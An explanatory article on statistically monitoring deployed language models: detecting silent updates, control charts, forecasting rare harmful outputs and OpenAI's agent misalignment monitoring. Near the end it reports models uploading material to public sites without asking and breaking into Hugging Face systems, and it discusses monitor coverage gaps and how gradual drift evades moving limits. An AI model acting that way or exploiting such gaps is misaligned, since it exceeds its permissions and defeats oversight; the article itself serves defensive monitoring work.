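These prompts become very sensitive at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of token is. If the model's internal scores for the two leading tokens differ by g, and other tokens are negligible, the first token has probability

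1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where T is the temperature. Suppose an update raises g from 0 to 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent, which would take tens of thousands of replies to notice. At 0.01, it rises to 88 per cent. If g had started at 1, the first token would have been practically certain both before and after the update, so low temperatures help only when there is a near tie.

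Ties are easy to find because computers round the scores and processing adds a little noise. The method sends random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer, called border inputs. The analyst then records 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs and later compares them with three new answers to each. The method found at least one border input on 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints.

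Three answers reveal little about any single prompt, because if two tokens are exactly tied, all three answers agree by chance one time in four. With such ties on all five prompts, every prompt gets unanimous answers in only about one in 1,000 checks. After an update breaks the ties, unanimous answers become normal.

On an extended version of the earlier benchmark, with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year with hourly checks. A low-temperature version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at a comparable cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

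In a live trial on 53 endpoints, daily checks over 23 days found eight lasting changes. A change counted only if the answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then differed from it for at least four. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. This confirmation is better evidence than the first study had, although a complete replacement is one of the easiest changes to detect.

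### A fault in a minority of requests

These tests work best when every request goes to the changed model. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded only some of the answers from Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and the third made the system select lower-quality responses too often.

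According to Anthropic's postmortem, the routing bug began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine load-balancing change then made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of these requests. About 30 per cent of users of the coding tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic announced on 12 September, in its incident log *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes of the reported problems.

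Willison's blog post about the incident, *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation of why its evaluations missed the bugs. The evaluations didn't capture the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

Another possible reason is that averaging diluted the bug's effect. Suppose the bug lowered each affected answer's score by half a standard deviation. By the formula for averages, if 0.8 per cent of answers were affected, the mean score on a 1,000-question evaluation would fall by 0.13 standard errors, too little to notice. At 16 per cent, it would fall by 2.5 standard errors, still inside 3-sigma limits. Both figures assume that the evaluation's requests went through the same faulty routing as users' requests.

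A chart of real traffic could have done better. With a million judged outputs a day, the 0.8 per cent fault would shift the daily mean by 4 standard errors. If ordinary differences between days make the daily standard deviation five times as large as sampling error alone, the shift is only 0.8 daily standard deviations, which a Shewhart chart would take weeks to detect. On a smoothed chart with λ = 0.1, the same shift would eventually reach 3.5 standard deviations of the smoothed mean. At 16 per cent, the fault would shift the daily mean by 16 daily standard deviations, and any of these charts would signal at once.

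Dividing the traffic by server would have helped even more. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) mentions the difficulty of running Claude on three hardware platforms. If the faulty answers all come from one group of servers that handles 0.8 per cent of the traffic, a chart of that group alone shifts by about 45 standard errors, compared with 4 on a chart of all traffic. The odd characters would have been even easier to detect, because answers to English questions should almost never contain, say, Thai letters. A simple program could have counted such answers with few false flags, and a CUSUM of the count could have signalled after a handful of them.

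Hourly probes from outside would have had difficulty detecting the fault in its early stage. If each probe had a 0.8 per cent chance of reaching a faulty server, a day's 24 probes would have had only an 18 per cent chance of including a faulty reply. Even with a 16 per cent chance per probe, about four of the 24 replies would have been faulty, and the average log probabilities would have moved by only about a sixth as much as if every server had the fault.

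Probes can also miss a change that happens outside the model. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products, and states that the API was not affected. A probe of the API would therefore have missed them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) adds that the changes affected different slices of traffic on different schedules, so users reported very different symptoms depending on when and for what they used the tool. To detect such changes, an operator has to monitor the outputs of the finished product.

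### From a changed model to a rare failure

The studies of APIs show that an outsider can detect many changes to a language model for a few dollars a year or less, but can't tell from the signal what a change does. An update that makes dangerous medical advice ten times as common might move the log probabilities after the letter "x" by the same amount as one that eliminates it. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't even distinguish a new model from new hardware, and they see it as a cheap first check that can prompt a closer investigation.

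Rare events are a problem for that investigation too. Suppose the company's model gives a change signal on the day its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. By the rule of three, staff would have to test about 300,000 ordinary prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure, and a single failure wouldn't show that the rate had risen.

Failures can also increase without any change to the model. If users discover a phrase that gets round the model's safeguards and share it on a forum, dangerous answers may become more common while the weights, and the replies to "x", stay the same.

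None of these studies ran T-squared or MEWMA on a language model's output statistics and checked the signals against known rare failures. Three studies came closest. Zhang and colleagues used MEWMA, but on credit models and to detect a change that affected many customers. Helm and colleagues monitored language-model agents, but in a simulation and with a Shewhart chart of one coordinate. Chauvin and colleagues monitored commercial models, but with one fixed prompt and no record of harmful outputs.

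An operator with good logs could run the missing test without waiting for a real incident. It could take several months of ordinary outputs, insert known failures at a rate of one in 100,000 from a chosen day onwards, and recompute the daily statistics. It could then run T-squared, MEWMA and a CUSUM of judged failures at the same false-alarm rate and compare their detection delays. By the 1/e² law, T-squared and MEWMA should hardly react unless one of the statistics is nearly a count of the failures. The experiment would also measure how much the statistics vary from day to day and how often the judge flags harmless outputs, both of which were assumed in the calculations.

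## What if the baseline keeps changing for legitimate reasons?

Every chart so far compares new outputs with those from a baseline period. This works only if outputs would still resemble the baseline when nothing has gone wrong. A deployed model rarely meets this condition, because its users, instructions, tools and weights all keep changing for ordinary reasons.

Usage alone changes on several time scales. In its Economic Index report for June, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up about 35 per cent of Claude's chat conversations on weekdays and just under 50 per cent at weekends. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Usage also shifts over months. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026,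 while personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent. Some students were on holiday, and many casual users had just signed up. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 per cent in a year, according to an OpenAI study reported by Gizmodo.

Suppose the company's model refuses 3 per cent of personal requests and 1 per cent of all others. If personal use rises from 35 to 50 per cent at the weekend, the overall refusal rate rises from 1.7 to 2.0 per cent, even though the model treats each kind of request as before. The company could compare Saturdays only with other Saturdays, but it would need almost two years to collect 100 baseline days.

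### Adjusting for the mix of requests

A quicker remedy is to compute the rate that the company would have seen with the baseline mix of requests:

adjusted rate = Σ (baseline share of category c) × (today's rate in category c).

On the Saturday in the example, this is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.7 per cent, the same as on a weekday.

The adjustment makes estimates of rare failure rates noisier. If a category is an eighth as common today as it was in the baseline, each of today's failures in it counts as eight. The adjustment also misses differences within a category. In Anthropic's March report, people who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was still about 3 points among people who brought the same narrow task. An influx of new users could therefore lower the success rate even after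 the company adjusts for task.

An adjusted chart can also hide real harm. If users start asking twice as many dangerous questions, the model may give twice as many dangerous answers while the rate of such answers per dangerous question stays the same. The company therefore needs the raw count to judge the harm, as well as the adjusted rate to judge the model.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reweights individual past cases, so it doesn't require defined categories. A classifier learns to tell recent inputs from old ones, and its output is used to estimate, for each old case, the ratio of how common inputs like it are now to how common they were before. That ratio is the case's weight. When a new case arrives with its correct answer, the method measures the model's error and finds the weighted share of cases with larger errors. If the weights are accurate and the relationship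 between inputs and answers hasn't changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

A running score then tracks the evidence against that even spread. If it is designed to detect unusually large errors, the score is multiplied by 1.45 when only 5 per cent of cases have a larger error than the current one, and by 0.55 when 95 per cent do. The chart signals when the score reaches c times its starting value, and the probability that it ever gives a false alarm is at most 1/c.

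Prinster and colleagues tested the method on data from a survey of medical spending. After 500 new cases, they changed the mix of people in a way that did not make the model's predictions less reliable. Only the unweighted version raised unnecessary alarms. In another test, they changed the relationship between inputs and answers, which the chart should detect. Weighting barely slowed detection, with an average delay of 115.8 cases compared with 114.8 without it.

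A separate monitor of the inputs helps to find the cause. If only the main chart signals, the relationship has probably changed. If both signal, the inputs have probably moved too far from the old cases for reweighting to work. But the method needs a right answer for each case and old cases that resemble the new ones. A chatbot company often has neither when users start making a new kind of request.

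### Starting again after each update

When the company changes the model, it can discard the old baseline and begin a new Phase I, but updates may come too often for that. Anthropic's account of Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 lists three changes, introduced on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April and reversed or fixed on 7, 10 and 20 April. The longest interval between consecutive dates was 22 days, too short for a 100-day Phase I.

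The company can shorten the restart by keeping the old covariance matrix and re-estimating only the 50 means. If the old matrix is accurate and the update did not change the statistics' normal variation or correlations, 20 days of data are enough for a usable chart. Allowing for error in the new means raises the T-squared limit by 5%, from 82.4 to 86.5.

A new baseline also includes any fault that came with the update. If the new version produces ten serious failures a day instead of one, a chart with limits calculated from the new version's data will treat ten as normal. The company therefore has to compare the two versions before it accepts the new baseline.

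A gradual rollout, one of the measures Anthropic adopted after the incident, allows that comparison on traffic from the same days. Suppose the company sends a random 1 per cent of requests, or 10,000 a day, to the new version. Weekends and news stories affect both versions alike, so most of the ordinary variation between days cancels out. After a week, a difference of about 0.16 percentage points in the refusal rate would reach 3 standard errors. The rollout is much less useful for detecting serious failures. Even if the new version failed seriously once in every 100,000 outputs, it would produce only one such failure every ten days on average.

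An operator who rents a model from a provider may not know when to restart the chart. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning the model version where the provider allows it, running an evaluation after every update and continuing to monitor production data. Pinning lets the operator choose when to adopt announced updates, but the provider can still change the servers, software or safety filters around the model.

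### Fixed test prompts

Sending the same prompts every day prevents changes in usage from affecting the results. The log-probability test of Chauvin and colleagues does this and costs very little to run. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a version that checks behaviour the operator cares about. The operator groups prompts by risk, sets a pass mark for each group, and holds back any update that falls short until someone has reviewed it.

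One test of this approach used 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. The prompts were grouped by task, including authentication, data validation and structured output such as JSON. Code for authentication and databases stayed stable across models, while the JSON tasks changed more. An overall pass rate could have hidden this difference.

The trial was small, and Chishti and colleagues set the pass marks by intuition. Some prompts passed in one run and failed in the next. With random failures like these, a strict pass mark can block many harmless updates. If a group has ten prompts, each run five times with a 1 per cent chance of a random failure per run, a pass mark of 100 per cent will stop about 40 per cent of harmless updates. Random failures also make single results hard to interpret. One function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one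 day and failed a security test the next. Chishti and colleagues take this as a sign of a silent change by the provider, but it could also have been chance.

A fixed set of prompts is also unlikely to include any that trigger rare failures. Suppose one request in 100,000 makes the model fail, and the company draws 1,000 prompts at random from its traffic. The set has a 1 per cent chance of containing a trigger, whereas live traffic would contain about ten failures every day. Running the set every day for a year doesn't raise that chance, because the prompts are the same. Repetition helps only if the model's answers vary randomly, so that an ordinary prompt occasionally produces a failure.

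Some failures can't be triggered by a single prompt. One of the bugs in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, after which the software kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. A test that sends a prompt and reads the reply would have missed this bug because the session is never idle that long. Anthropic reports that its evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

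### Letting the limits move

The company can also keep monitoring live traffic and re-estimate the limits from recent data. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) distinguishes several kinds of reference window. A fixed window keeps the same baseline until someone resets it. A sliding window has a constant length and moves forward with the data. A growing window keeps its starting point and adds each new observation, so it adapts more and more slowly. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) uses a sliding reference on one dataset and a fixed reference on another, and notes that the fixed one needs much less computation.

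Helm and colleagues compared fixed and moving limits on agents that learn from each other. They simulated five agents, each made up of the language model GPT-4o-mini and a memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had answers that never changed, and ten had answers that changed from time to time, like questions about the weather or a share price. Each agent began with the answers to a different fifth of the questions. At every step, it asked another agent, chosen at random, five questions and could store the replies.

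The agents had to keep learning to stay accurate. When Helm and colleagues stopped them from replacing old answers, their accuracy on the ten questions whose answers changed fell to about 20 per cent, no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent memories did much better on those ten, and both kinds were almost perfect on the other 40.

To chart the whole group, Helm and colleagues reduced its answers to one number per step:

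1. They put all 50 questions to every agent and converted the answers to embeddings.
2. They measured the distance between every pair of agents, including the same agent at different steps. This was the square root of the summed squared differences between their embeddings, divided by the number of questions.
3. They placed each agent at each step as a point on a line, so that the distances between points matched the measured distances as closely as possible.
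4. They measured how far the five points at one step were from the five at another, and used these distances to place each step as a single point on a new line.

The chart plots the position of that point. The position has no natural unit, but two steps have nearby positions when the group gave similar answers at both.

The fixed limits, calculated from steps 100 to 300, were three standard deviations above and below the mean. After step 300 the value drifted down and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, although the agents were only learning. The value stayed mostly inside the moving limits, which were calculated from the previous 200 steps.

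Helm and colleagues made the comparison retrospectively, calculating the positions from the whole record, so each position depends partly on later answers. They explain that a live chart would have to fix the coordinates using a reference period, which would bring back some of the dependence on an old baseline.

### How a moving window absorbs a shift

Helm and colleagues also prove a lemma showing that a chart with moving limits can detect a lasting shift only for a limited time. Suppose the mean shifts once and stays at its new level, and the limits are computed from the last w observations. After w steps, the window contains only data from after the shift, so the chance of a signal returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate.

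The signal fades long before that. The approximation in the paper's appendix moves only the centre of the limits, but a window that mixes old and new data also has a larger standard deviation, which widens the limits. If a fraction f of the window comes from after a shift of δ standard deviations, the window's mean has moved by fδ and its standard deviation has grown by a factor of √(1 + f(1 − f)δ²). The table shows the effect of a lasting shift of four standard deviations with a window of 200 steps, ignoring random error in the limits.

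| Steps since the shift | Centre of the limits | Upper limit | Chance of a signal at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 14% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 8.7 | about 0.0001% |
| 200 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 0.27% |

The chance of a signal would stay at 84 per cent at every step if the limits were fixed. With moving limits, the chart almost certainly signals in the first few steps but rarely does after 50. For a while, the limits are so wide that a signal is even less likely than before the shift. A larger shift doesn't help for long, because it widens the limits in proportion. However large the shift, the average value after it falls back inside the 3-sigma limits once post-shift data fill a tenth of the window, or 20 steps.

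With moving limits, a small shift may never produce a useful signal. If the mean moves by one standard deviation, a chart with fixed limits has a 99 per cent chance of signalling at least once in the next 200 steps. With moving limits the chance is about 60 per cent, not far above the false-alarm chance of just over 40 per cent for the same period.

A longer window absorbs a shift more slowly, but it also adapts more slowly to legitimate change. A shorter window gives less precise estimates of the limits. By the formula Helm and colleagues give for independent normal data, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.3 per cent with a window of 200 to 0.9 per cent with a window of 20.

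A CUSUM with a moving reference has the same weakness. It can accumulate evidence of a shift only while the shift is entering the reference window, because after that the new data look normal.

### Learning against security

Moving limits can also absorb harmful change if it is gradual enough. Helm and colleagues derive a trade-off from this. Moving limits tolerate legitimate learning but aren't guaranteed to detect harmful drift. Fixed limits don't absorb the drift, but they signal after any legitimate shift larger than their width. Helm and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate change and detect every adversary.

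The proof assumes that in-control values are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation violates this assumption, because the value drifts while the agents learn normally. They expect the results to hold for data whose dependence fades with time, though the proofs would be harder. They also assume how the agents' behaviour affects the charted value rather than deriving it.

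According to the theorem, fixed limits detect harmful drift, but the proof covers only the failures of the two approaches. Fixed limits can be slow too. A 3-sigma chart takes about 155 steps to signal a lasting shift of half a standard deviation.

The conjecture seems most plausible for a monitor that measures only how much the answers have changed. An operator often knows more, such as when an update went out or which answers should never change. In the simulation, normal learning should not alter the answers to the 40 unchanging questions. A chart of accuracy on those questions, with fixed limits, would not flag legitimate learning and could detect false answers spreading among the agents. It would miss a fault confined to the ten changing questions.

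### A second chart with a fixed reference

The company can run one chart with moving limits to detect sudden changes and a second with a fixed reference to track the total change since launch. Suppose four updates in a year each make answers 5 per cent longer. The moving chart may signal after each update, and each time the staff may reasonably decide that 5 per cent is harmless. By the end of the year, answers are 22 per cent longer than at launch, and only the fixed chart shows the total increase.

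The fixed chart will also signal after legitimate changes, so staff should treat a signal as a reason to explain the accumulated difference from the baseline. If they can trace it to known updates and a different mix of requests, they can approve a new baseline and keep the old one on record. This takes work, but it means the baseline changes only when a person decides to change it.

For serious failures, the company can set the normal rate p₀ in a Bernoulli CUSUM to the highest rate it is willing to accept, say one in a million, instead of estimating it from past data. If failures rise to ten a day and stay there, the CUSUM will keep signalling every time the staff restart it. On a chart with a 100-day moving baseline, ten a day will have become the baseline after 100 days.

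## Can rare failures be found without waiting for them to accumulate?

Even a well-designed CUSUM needs several failures before it signals. If each failure could injure someone, the company would rather have a warning before the first one. A record of good and bad outputs can't give that warning, but it leaves out useful information about whether a request that got a safe answer came close to getting a dangerous one.

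### The probability behind each answer

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a request produces a particular behaviour the request's elicitation probability. They use these probabilities to forecast what a model will do on far more requests than they tested.

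Much of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the forecast concentrates on those. It starts by converting each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, says that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, then far enough into a Gumbel tail

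ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one request in n exceeds. Converted back to a probability, this is the forecast Q(n) of the highest elicitation probability among n requests:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(1/a), where C = e^(b/a).

Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor, which is below 1.

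Suppose the company tests 1,000 requests for dangerous medical instructions. The highest elicitation probability is one in 100,000, and the tenth highest, which marks the top 1 per cent, is one in a million. The values of −ln Q are 11.5 and 13.8, so the factor is 11.5/13.8, or 0.83. The table continues the series.

| Requests | −ln Q | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
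| 1,000 | 11.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 8.0 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.7 | 1 in 780 |

The test would almost certainly have produced no failures, but it implies that a million such requests would include one with about a 0.13 per cent chance of causing a failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, they computed the probability that the model under test would give one specified harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They then used a small set of requests to forecast the highest probability in a large set, and compared the forecast with the true value.

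Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 per cent of cases. Across all the models and set sizes tested, the share was 72 per cent and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both figures for the full set describe the same forecasts, the 28 per cent that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000.

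The Gumbel method still did better than fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Forecasts from the normal fit were too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel method. This matters because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained a key term from the dangerous instructions. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten. Probabilities large enough to measure with a few hundred samples leave less room for error on this scale, so the improvement may be weak evidence of accuracy on one-in-a-million failures. They also tried 100,000 system prompts on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On these questions,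 the forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the normal fit.

An operator usually wants to know how many failures to expect, which depends on all the requests and not only the riskiest. If request i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure among n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This can be high even if every pᵢ is tiny. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. Forecasts of this quantity from 1,000 requests had an average error of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of 20. The company's failure rate rises only tenfold in the running example, so a forecast with this much error couldn't reliably tell the normal rate from the higher one.

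The forecasts also assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test set. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. The longest forecasts they checked extrapolated across about three orders of magnitude, but forecasting a year of the company's traffic from 1,000 tests means extrapolating across more than five.

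A break in the tail would be harder to notice. Suppose one request in 100,000 contains an odd phrase that makes the model fail every time, and weaker forms of the phrase have no effect. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly miss the phrase, as would a fixed set of test prompts. The line through the test's ten highest scores would then not reflect the phrase's effect, so the forecast would look sound but be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

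### Making failures common in order to measure them

Computing the probability of one specified answer leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. To estimate the probability that the model gives any harmful answer, the company has to sample answers and judge them, and estimating a probability of one in a million would take millions of samples per request. Importance sampling needs fewer samples because it draws them from a different model that fails often, then corrects for the difference between the two models.

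Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the technique to language models. They draw k answers x₁, …, x_k from an unsafe version of the model and estimate the elicitation probability as

(1/k) × Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 if the judge marks the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise, while P and Q are the probabilities of that answer under the real model and the unsafe model. Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the unsafe model one time in two. On average, each harmful answer gets a weight of 0.0002. If 250 of 500 answers are harmful, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000. If 500 answers were sampled directly from the real model, there would be a 95 per cent chance that none was harmful.

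The average is correct for any unsafe model that can produce every answer the real model can, but how much the estimate varies depends on which unsafe model the analyst uses. If the unsafe model words its harmful answers differently from the real one, most of those answers get weights close to zero and a few rare answers determine the result.

Angell and colleagues therefore look for an unsafe model that stays close to the original. They compute the average difference between the model's activations on unsafe and safe examples, and add a multiple of it to the activations as the model generates text. They can keep this modified model close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities or by switching back to the original after the opening tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the test requests.

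The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The direct estimates used 10,000 answers per request, so they can't be used to confirm probabilities much lower than that. If a request had a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, 10,000 answers would include no harmful ones about 99 per cent of the time.

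### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Direct sampling had already shown that a single answer is a poor guide to rare failures. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, without trying to trick the models. They compared one answer to each request, generated by always taking the most probable token, with 10,000 answers sampled at random. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

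| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one in 10,000 attempts, so the 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't mean that the model usually complies.

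Some of the rise could also come from the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marked one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, 63 per cent of requests would appear to get a harmful answer from a model that never gave one. But if errors were spread evenly over the requests, a false-positive rate of two in 100,000 would account for all of Olmo-3-7B's 17.9 per cent, so the rate on that model's answers can't have been much higher. Most of Llama's 74 per cent is therefore real, unless the judge makes many more mistakes on Llama's style of refusal.

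Importance sampling could help the company most before an update goes out. Suppose the company keeps 300 dangerous medical requests, and an update raises their average chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 100,000. Sampling 500 answers to each request from each version would yield, on average, 0.15 harmful answers from the old version and 1.5 from the new one, too few to tell the versions apart. If the 10- to 20-fold gain held at these probabilities, the same number of samples would be equivalent to 1.5 to 3 million direct samples. That many direct samples would yield an average of 1.5 to 3 harmful answers from the old version and 15 to 30 from the new one, so the company could stop the update the same night.

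The exact wording of the 300 requests would affect the result. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change a request's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so the company should include several versions of each. The company would also need the model's internal activations, which a customer who rents a model through an API doesn't have.

### Reviewing every output

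Both methods work on requests that someone has chosen to test. A judge that reads every real output can also find failures nobody thought to test for, and the company can respond to the first one.

OpenAI monitors its own coding agents' trajectories, which are records of the steps an agent took on a task. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company said in March 2026 that its monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them from staff testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

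If there were 30 million trajectories, about one in 30,000 led to a moderate alert, or seven a day, which is few enough for people to read. At the same rate, the company with a million outputs a day would get about 33 alerts, compared with 1,000 false flags from a judge that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless outputs.

By the rule of three, zero cases in 30 million trajectories puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate at one in 10 million. That assumes that trajectories are independent, that the rate stayed the same for five months and that the monitor recognises every case. If the monitor catches only a share r of them, the limit is

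3/(r × 30 million).

If r is one in five, as it was for the production judge in *Catching One in Five*, the limit rises to one in 2 million. The count of zero would then be compatible with as many as 15 serious cases in the five months.

OpenAI's one reported check on r was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. The monitor may do worse on cases that nobody noticed. Even for noticeable cases, 30 reports without a miss would still be consistent with a miss rate of 10 per cent.

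OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with successive layers: probes on the model's activations, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and human staff. Layering can save a great deal of computing, because the layers that use the most need to examine only what earlier layers pass on. However, each layer can miss real cases, and these losses compound. If each of three successive layers passes on 90 per cent of the real cases it receives, only 73 per cent get through all three.

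OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. Audits of unflagged trajectories work well for finding common misses but can't rule out very rare ones. If staff read 3,000 unflagged trajectories chosen at random and found nothing, the upper limit on the rate of serious cases would still be one in 1,000, or 30,000 in 30 million. Recorded and simulated cases give a better estimate of r for the same amount of reading, if real cases resemble them.

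Incomplete monitoring also limits what can be concluded from seeing zero failures. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, reports estimates by the evaluation group METR that 99.2 per cent of internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agent Codex was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used stronger models through another internal interface, the estimate was roughly 75 to 94 per cent, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions. A gap of 0.8 per cent hardly changes the rule-of-three limit if the missing traffic is like the rest, but the limit doesn't apply to the missing traffic if it comes from unusual setups where agents have more freedom.

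The March figure of zero counted only the most serious category, and only in coding work, so later disclosures of other incidents do not contradict it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that models uploaded material to public file-hosting sites in October and January without asking the user. Those months fall roughly within the period that the March figures cover. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes the six cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months, so staff may have discovered the uploads long after they happened. In another incident, which OpenAI called the most severe of its kind so far, models under evaluation broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

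### Charting a precursor

Even waiting for the first serious case may take too long. Jones and colleagues suggest using the highest elicitation probability as a live measure of how close a model is to an undesired behaviour. The company could include this number in a MEWMA chart with other possible precursors, such as a judge's mean severity score and the daily count of near misses. All three can be measured every day, even when nothing fails.

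A chart of precursors can give a warning only if the cause that makes failures more common also changes the precursor in many more outputs than fail. Suppose a severity score follows a normal distribution and an output fails if it scores more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, which one in a million does. An update that made every output slightly worse, raising its score by 0.49 standard deviations, would increase the failure rate to one in 100,000. With a million outputs a day, that shift is 490 times the standard error of the daily mean. Any chart would signal at once, even if ordinary differences between days were five times as large as the sampling error.

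The update could also produce the same number of failures by turning nine ordinary outputs a day into dangerous ones and leaving the others unchanged. The mean score would then rise by about 0.05 standard errors, one ten-thousandth of its rise in the previous case.

Which case is more realistic depends on the failure. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that many harmful requests have a small chance of succeeding, so an update that weakens refusals might well raise many of these chances at once. A leaked password or a phrase that disables the safeguards is more likely to affect only a few outputs.

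### The highest probability each day

The highest elicitation probability seen so far is unsuitable for a control chart because it can never fall. In the earlier example, it goes from one in 15,000 to one in 780 as the number of requests grows from 10,000 to a million, although the model hasn't changed. The company should instead chart the highest value from a fixed number of requests each day.

The Gumbel formula shows how sensitive this chart would be. The score ψ of the day's riskiest request has a standard deviation of 1.28/|a|. If risky requests become R times as common throughout the tail, the average moves up by ln R/|a|. In standard deviations, the shift is

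ln R / 1.28,

or 1.8 for a tenfold rise and 0.54 for a doubling. The next table compares the approximate delay on a smoothed chart of this score, with λ = 0.1 and a false alarm about every 500 days, with the delay of a CUSUM of judged failures that gives one about every 1,000 days.

| Rise | Highest daily score | CUSUM, normally 1 failure in a million | CUSUM, normally 1 in 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
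| Tenfold | 5 days | 13 hours | 12 days |
| Doubling | 4 weeks | 12 days | 150 days |

Counting failures works better than monitoring the precursor if the company normally has one failure a day and a good judge. The precursor becomes useful when failures are so rare that the count is nearly always zero.

Neither the normal failure rate nor the number of requests appears in the formula, so measuring 10,000 requests a day would be as sensitive as measuring a million. This saves a lot of computing but relies heavily on the assumption about the tail. The requests that cause failures have to lie on the same line as the riskiest of the 10,000, and a change has to move them all together. Jones and colleagues' forecasts are evidence that the line often holds for a fixed model and a fixed kind of request. They didn't study how the line moves when the model or the kind of request changes.

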